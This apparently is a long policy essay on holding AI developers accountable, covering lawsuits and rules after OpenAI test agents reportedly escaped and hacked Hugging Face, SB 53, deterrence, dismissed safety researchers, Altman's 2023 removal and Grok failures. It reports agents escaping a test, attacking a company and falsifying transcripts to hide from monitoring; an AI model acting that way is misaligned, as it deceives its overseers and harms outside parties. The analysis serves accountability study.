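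He also used Altman's public statements about slowing down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him as calling the injunction a rare request that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed". The argument is rhetorically effective but legally doubtful. Altman had supported coordinated limits on the whole industry, while the injunction would bind one company. Florida courts also normally require a substantial likelihood of winning the underlying case before they grant a temporary injunction. A judge might agree that ChatGPT harms children but still find that this doesn't justify control over models that nobody in Florida can use.

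OpenAI replied that it had just paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed training three days after Florida filed the motion but didn't announce this until weeks later. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* in late September. Whatever the merits of the order Florida requested, the episode is a good argument for enforceable orders, because a judge could have required OpenAI to give notice before it resumed training.

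### Other inquiries and claims

Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records about the intrusion. This protects evidence while they decide whether to sue, but doesn't commit them to any action. The coalition blames inadequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released" in July, when the main problem was that an unreleased model had escaped from a test.

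The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice, so it usually obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company violates it. A Senate subcommittee is also investigating. It can compel testimony and publicly embarrass executives, but it cannot fine them.

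Some private organisations have gone further than the government. In November Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to AI development and arguing that the companies could not adequately control their systems. Such a broad order would be difficult to obtain because American courts usually require plaintiffs to show a specific injury of their own, and a risk to humanity is shared by everyone.

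Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, could show a specific injury but decided not to sue, so OpenAI faces no damages claim from the company and no private trial at which it would have to explain its actions. Public accountability is still possible because California's claims do not depend on Hugging Face's consent.

Regulators have sometimes accepted promises instead of imposing penalties. Canadian officials pressed OpenAI after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had flagged an alleged mass shooter's account in 2025 without alerting police. Engadget reports that OpenAI then agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement. A federal privacy investigation in Canada also ended in commitments in 2026, partly because the federal privacy commissioner can publish findings and negotiate agreements but cannot impose fines. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI over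 the shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The table separates what the various bodies allege from what they are still investigating and what they have found.

| Body | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| California | Allegation, with no ruling when it sued | OpenAI's testing, safety claims and response to subpoenas |
| Florida | Allegation, with an injunction request pending in late September | ChatGPT's effects, and new model development |
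| Public Citizen and others | Allegation | Four companies' control over their AI systems |
| Fifteen states | Demand to preserve records | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| FTC | Inquiry | The AI industry |
| Senate subcommittee | Inquiry | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| Canada's privacy authorities | Finding, followed by commitments | Privacy |

At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot before California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. Those lawsuits are about what ChatGPT tells its users, so winning one would not establish that OpenAI tested its agents carelessly.

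### Whether SB 53 required a report

Bonta's two claims rest on older, more general laws, even though California has a law for the most advanced AI systems, SB 53. The definitions in SB 53 help explain why. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts, and a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

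*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four clauses. An event that meets any one of them qualifies.

| Clause | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody has reported an injury |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. The intrusion was too small |
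| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

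The second clause is not met because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers this type of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Hugging Face reported that agents had accessed five customer datasets, and even a high estimate of its repair costs would be far below $1 billion.

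The state's best argument rests on the fourth clause, which has three parts, the first being deception. An agent that escapes through a software flaw has bypassed a control but hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The agents that falsified their transcripts probably did deceive someone, if they meant to hide their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

The second part excludes tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could argue that it had removed safeguards to bring out a model's worst behaviour, but its tests probably don't fall under this exception because they were designed to find out whether models could exploit software.

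The third part is the most uncertain, because it requires a materially increased risk of a catastrophe and nobody knows exactly how to measure that risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the intrusion evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed, a statement that helps the state's case. OpenAI could answer that the intrusion resulted from a rare combination of events and that its released products have stronger safeguards.

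If the fourth clause applied, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI met that deadline, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries each year, much as Denmark's aviation regulator does.

The first public dispute about SB 53 concerned the duty to follow published safety frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring those safeguards only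 if a model can also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The allegation is plausible, but it depends on how one reads a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise. A company has little incentive to make its promises precise if vague ones are easier to defend. Bonta makes a related allegation in his lawsuit, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and he could support it with internal documents that The Midas Project did not have.

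### Reporting duties in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act has tougher penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The July intrusion looks much more clearly reportable under the code than in California, because the code covers cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt.

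The European Commission faces two obstacles, however. Its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on models that a company has not put on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, which gives the Commission a better argument for jurisdiction.

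New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so it too could exclude an escape that injures nobody. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Law | Time to report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
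| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Defenders of California's approach see reporting as a first step. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as starting with transparency to gather evidence for later regulation. That is a reasonable plan for a new technology. But the July intrusion was probably the most informative AI incident yet, and a law meant to gather evidence should not leave unclear whether a developer had to report it.

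### Whether the fines can deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, F the fine, and p the chance that a regulator imposes it. A company that cares only about money will obey if

pF > G.

The fines in these laws are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If its annual revenue is $70 billion, an unconfirmed figure, it takes in about $133,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would then equal about seven and a half minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation would equal about 23 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days of revenue, although the Commission would use turnover from the previous financial year, when OpenAI was much smaller.

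Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by skipping a precaution, while revenue shows only how easily it could pay. Suppose that isolating a hacking test properly would delay a new model by two weeks, costing the developer $50 million. A fine of $1 million could not deter the developer from skipping the precaution, even if the fine were certain. If the chance of being fined were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. The EU's $2.1 billion would be enough if the developer saw more than a 2.4% chance of paying it in full.

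Regulators can narrow the gap by counting violations separately. If each failure to report an incident violated SB 53, the maximum penalty for 80 unreported incidents would be $80 million, or ten hours of revenue. But each incident would have to meet the law's definition, and the July intrusion itself may not meet it.

The formula also leaves out other losses. If L stands for lost business, legal costs and lost permits, the condition becomes

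p(F + L) > G.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, but its other losses were probably hundreds of millions, so the fines alone badly understate the deterrent. OpenAI had no permit to lose, and its reported revenue kept rising after the intrusion, so its other losses may be much smaller unless a court orders it to stop some of its work.

Even a large fine would do little to deter staff who sincerely thought the repairs had worked, but it could give managers a reason to pay for better checks beforehand.

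### Starting softly and escalating

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start by persuading companies to comply and escalate only if that fails. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and, above it, warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or revocation of a licence. Most cases should end near the base, because most companies will cooperate when they know what could follow.

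They argue that a regulator that punishes every error gives companies a reason to hide information and dispute each accusation, but companies that don't intend to comply will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The threat of a severe penalty makes the milder methods work, even if the regulator rarely imposes one. For the same reason, a small first fine can still deter a company if the next sanction would be much worse.

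In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing *Politico*, reports that he opened an investigation in September 2026. He issued a subpoena that month and sued in November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. OpenAI can fairly argue that the lawsuit came quickly, but Bonta can answer that the company had already made commitments and that he sued only after it withheld information.

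But the pyramid has gaps. SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation and no harsher penalty, and no American regulator can suspend a developer's permission to train or test models because developers don't need permission. The White House accord contains no penalties. The EU has more of these levels. The Commission can demand information, require a developer to reduce risks, impose a fine or order a model off the market, but withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a company from testing an unreleased one.

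Enforcement also depends on regulators' willingness to use their strongest powers, and California has a financial reason to hesitate. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's lawsuit is evidence that this has not stopped the state from acting, though enforcing an order that drives investment elsewhere would be harder than seeking one.

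An injunction could fill part of the gap. For example, a judge could bar OpenAI from running hacking tests until an outside expert confirmed that the test environment was isolated from the internet. California used a similar power against Cruise. But an injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Meta or Google, which could continue testing under their own rules.

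## Who loses a post, who keeps it and who returns

An injunction would bind OpenAI as a company, but it would not determine who at the company keeps the authority to approve tests. No public report shows that OpenAI disciplined any manager with authority over the July 2026 tests.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported on 12 July that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face eight days later, so his exit isn't evidence of a sanction. He left during a reorganisation that combined the safety teams with research under Mia Glaese, a vice-president, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

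The best evidence that executives received a relevant warning is a *New York Times* investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the July intrusion, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no safeguards. This warning is more damaging than the general security complaints Reuters reported in November, because weak monitoring was one reason nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

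The newspaper did not identify the executives who replied. Employees told it that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This description of their usual roles does not show who answered the emails or approved the restart on 7 July. In August Brockman told CNBC that he and Altman were each "a constant" at a company where other leaders came and went, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*. Keeping their posts does not count as insider rehabilitation without evidence tying either of them to a specific failure.

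In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, called for the company to replace its management and for the board to be liable if it did nothing. The emails are a good reason to find out who dismissed the warning, but a weaker reason to remove every senior manager, since some may never have heard about the warning.

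### The dismissals of October 2026

The OpenAI employees who publicly lost their jobs that autumn worked on safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI did not link their dismissal to the incident.

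The dispute began with concern that developers would no longer be able to monitor models' written reasoning. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for developers to avoid models that reason without leaving a readable record. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during its investigation, was arguing internally that METR needed more access.

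On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that improved its performance but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

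All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and they believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them.

| Person | Reason given, by their account | Their reply | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
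| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI has not published details of the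 violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Anthropic has a similar concern, and when it gave METR's staff employee-like access in October, it told its own staff not to share its models' designs with them. An OpenAI researcher who passed Astra's design to an outsider would have broken a reasonable rule, whatever the motive. The three fired researchers say this did not happen. In their joint letter, they say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

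Korbak's job included talking to METR, and he also communicated with Greenblatt on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. Wang opened an executive's email. These facts are undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether sensitive information left the company and whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken employees for the same conduct.

A message in which one of the three shared Astra's confidential design would strongly support OpenAI, and a record showing that OpenAI had cleared everything they shared would support the researchers. If some of the other employees OpenAI questioned had used Signal for similar conversations and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Disappearing messages may have erased the best evidence for either side. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but an investigator could reasonably have seen them as concealment.

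Twenty House Democrats tried to obtain some of this evidence. In a letter of 29 October, they asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear would make future reviews less candid. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or an ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about their cases.

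### Earlier departures and the 2024 exit agreements

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, with the sensitive parts removed, for comment. He had also given board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

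Aschenbrenner's case resembles the 2026 case in that both involved safety staff, outside researchers and a disagreement about what was confidential. But OpenAI told Aschenbrenner which specific action it had fired him for. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation made the company look worse, and suggests the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. That is speculation, and legal advice could explain the company's silence in 2026 just as well.

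Other safety staff left by choice. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by May 2024, including the two dismissals. The superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its members to other research groups.

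People who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money for criticising it. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up his equity so that he could speak freely.

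Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken such equity back. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, so he may have been telling the truth. But not knowing could still be negligent, since a chief executive can fairly be expected to know about terms that could silence former staff. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise and removed the threat from its exit papers.

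### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 now limits what a large AI developer can do to an employee who gives a warning. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

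| Disclosure | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher warns a manager of a specific, catastrophic danger | Yes |
| The researcher tells the attorney general that the company is violating its published safety framework | Yes |
| The researcher warns a manager about a possible break-in that could not cause a catastrophe | Only if the warning also concerns a violation of SB 53 |
| The researcher gives the same information to METR or Redwood | No |
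| The researcher gives it to a journalist | No |

SB 53 therefore does not protect Korbak and Balesni's conversations with outside researchers, even if those conversations were meant to improve safety. It might protect their internal warnings. Both had argued that developers were losing the ability to monitor what models think, but a court would have to decide whether that loss amounted to a specific and substantial danger. Wang would also need to show that the law covers someone with her duties as a programme manager. A more general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors.

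SB 53's rules on proof favour the employee. Someone who sues must first show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the tougher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. To meet that standard, OpenAI would have to give the court the evidence it has so far kept private, because merely referring to a breach of trust would not be enough.

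SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for making them. It would not void a promise never to criticise a developer in a newspaper, so it addresses only part of the problem with the 2024 agreements.

### Sam Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no example. Later reporting cited by Transformer included an allegation that he had led one director to believe, falsely, that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner off the board.

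Altman's removal as chief executive of OpenAI lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed him, and 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Many had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company's survival. Altman returned as chief executive under an agreement that replaced most of the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; Sutskever had voted for the removal and then changed his mind. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he agreed to an investigation.

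Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events that led to Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the former board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced the same day that he would rejoin the board.

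Altman's supporters can make a strong case that the review cleared him. An experienced law firm heard from the people who had removed him, had far more evidence than the public, and found nothing that required his dismissal. It also confirmed that the old board had denied him a chance to answer the accusations. Testimony made public in 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lends their case some support. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but admitted that he had not checked some claims he had heard second-hand.

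But OpenAI's summary does not answer the most important question, which is whether Altman misled the directors. The phrase "did not mandate removal" leaves that possible, because a board may remove a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. Toner and McCauley said afterwards that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* also reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. An employee with damaging evidence would have had to risk angering a chief executive who was already back in charge.

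The order of events further weakened the review. Altman returned in November, and the directors overseeing the investigation had joined under the agreement that brought him back. They may have been fair, but a finding against him would have required them to remove a chief executive whose staff had just threatened to leave with him. The review is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid, though it gives good reason to think the old board acted hastily. The full report might settle whether this was insider rehabilitation, depending on its findings on particular allegations.

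The episode also exposes a problem with Bovens's model. The old board was a real forum that could impose a hard sanction, and did, but employees and investors could then pressure it into reversing the sanction. Any future board that wants to remove the head of an AI developer will know that they can do this.

### Two executives who came back

Kyle Vogt, who resigned as head of Cruise after its 2023 crash, had told staff that he took responsibility for the company's situation. By May 2024, he and two partners had raised $150 million for The Bot Company, which makes household robots. In 2025 investors reportedly valued it at about $2 billion. Vogt regained comparable authority at the new company without any regulator or court deciding how much of Cruise's failure was his.

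Anthony Levandowski's case involved theft rather than an accident. He was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project before he left in 2016 and joined Uber. Uber fired him in 2017, during a lawsuit over Google's trade secrets. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. By then he was running Pronto, which develops self-driving technology for trucks.

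These two cases show that people can return to authority in the technology industry after a very public failure, whether or not they were convicted. They do not show how common this is, because executives who never find another senior post get much less attention.

### How often people lose their posts elsewhere

Finance has better data on who loses their job. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had identified as responsible for misreporting companies' finances between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Of the 2,206 people, 28% faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

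Financial advisers fare very differently. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses records of all US advisers from 2005 to 2015. Its measure of misconduct includes settled customer complaints, regulatory sanctions and certain criminal cases. About half of advisers left their firm within a year of misconduct, and 44% of those who left had joined another firm in the industry within that year. The table gives these figures as shares of all advisers.

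| Position a year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Outside the industry | 27% | 9% |

A year after misconduct, 73% of advisers were still in the industry, compared with 91% of other advisers. Those who changed firms after misconduct tended to join ones that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Quick rehiring evidently returned many people to work without correcting the problem.

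Neither sample is a reliable guide to AI companies. The fraud study covered only managers whom an authority had already named, and no authority has named a manager over the July tests. Authorities may also find it easier to build a case against someone whose employer has already fired them, which would raise the 93% figure. Enforcement can take years, so some of the managers would probably have changed jobs anyway.

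Fraud usually involves deliberate deception, while the restart of OpenAI's tests may have been an honest misjudgment. The labour markets also differ. There are hundreds of thousands of financial advisers, whose disciplinary records anyone can look up in a public database, but only a few people have run a leading AI developer, and no register records their failures. An investor who wants that experience may accept a record that a bank would reject. These differences suggest that AI executives will lose their posts less often than the managers in the fraud study and find new ones more easily than most advisers, but nobody has measured how often either happens.

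### The case for letting people return

John Braithwaite, who helped to devise the enforcement pyramid, defended rehabilitation in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) by distinguishing two kinds of shaming. In stigmatisation, a community treats the offender as a bad person and an outcast. The offender then has little to gain from its approval and may seek out others who reject its rules. In reintegrative shaming, people clearly condemn the act but continue to respect the person, and afterwards accept them back.

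Letting executives return after admitting a serious mistake could make them more honest. Suppose, as an invented example, that an executive with 20 years left to work makes a serious mistake that has a 20% chance of coming to light if nobody admits it. If any serious mistake ends a career, the executive loses all 20 years by admitting it but an expected four by hiding it, so hiding it is the better choice. Now suppose that someone who admits a mistake loses authority for two years and can then return, while someone caught hiding one never returns. The executive now loses two years by admitting the mistake and still loses an expected four by hiding it, so admitting it is better.

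The result depends on the chance of discovery. If that fell to 5%, the expected loss from hiding the mistake would be one year, and the executive would be better off keeping quiet. A path back therefore complements independent investigation but cannot replace it.

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found some support for the theory in a study of Australian nursing homes, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Law* (1994). Homes complied better with the law after visits from inspectors who expressed disapproval while treating managers with respect, and worse after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers. But nursing homes deal with the same inspectors repeatedly, and their managers have much less power than the head of an AI developer.

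Reintegration in Braithwaite's sense requires several things that a return to office alone does not provide:

- Someone has to establish what the person did, so that the disapproval concerns a particular act.
- The disapproval has to come from people whose respect the person values or whose cooperation they need.
- The person has to acknowledge the fault, and ideally help to repair the harm.
- The community has to mark the end of the disapproval by accepting the person back.

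The financial advisers who quickly found new jobs often met only the last condition, since many of their new employers may never have disapproved. Altman also returned before anyone had publicly established what, if anything, he had done. Vogt acknowledged responsibility in general terms, but investors backed his next company without requiring him to account publicly for his own decisions at Cruise. Levandowski came closer to meeting all the conditions, because he admitted a specific crime and his sentence required him to give talks called "Why I went to federal prison", but he was pardoned before he had completed the process.

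The theory applies equally to the three people OpenAI dismissed in October. OpenAI has publicly condemned them for a breach of trust without saying what they did, and by their account it has not told them in writing either. Even if they did break a rule, they cannot acknowledge or repair a fault that nobody has specified, and their former colleagues cannot learn what to avoid.

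## Whether reviews and sanctions prevent a repeat

A developer can fix the exact fault behind one incident and then have another incident for much the same reason. To judge whether a response worked, it helps to separate the immediate cause, such as a bad line of code, from the organisational cause, such as having nobody check code before release. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, has had a long series of public failures that can be examined this way.

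### Four failures of Grok

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Grok was to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change, that "people make mistakes", and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin's tone was forgiving, but he still drew attention to one employee's background, although the reviewers' failure to catch the change was more useful to know about.

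On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said someone had circumvented its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025)). It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

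This is the clearest repeat in the series, because in both cases someone changed the prompt and the review process failed to stop it. After the February change, xAI removed the offending line but evidently did not secure the review process.

The July failure was worse. Late on 7 July, an update elsewhere in the code brought back some old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI tested the instructions and identified three as responsible, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI deleted the old code and restructured the system.

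By xAI's account, no employee had bypassed a rule this time, so the checks promised in May may have worked but not covered the way this change was made. The promised monitoring was less effective. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. in California, 16 hours in total. The immediate cause was new, but this was the third time in six months that instructions had gone live without an effective check on what they would do.

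In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children (FOX 5 DC, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).

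*X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies". X, Musk's social network, threatened consequences for users who made illegal content, then limited image editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (DW).

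| Failure | Who or what the company blamed | Repair | Official response | Did the next failure share the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Removed the instruction | None known | Largely. Review of the prompt failed again |
| May 2025 | An unnamed person who bypassed review | Published prompts; promised stricter review and constant monitoring | None known | Partly. The instructions arrived by another route, again without an effective check |
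| July 2025 | Old instructions in the code | Deleted the code and restructured the system | Turkey blocked some content; the European Commission asked X for information | Apparently not. Users asked for the images |
| Early 2026 | Users | Restricted images of real people | Investigations in Britain, the EU and California; lawsuits by Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore | Similar images were still possible in November |

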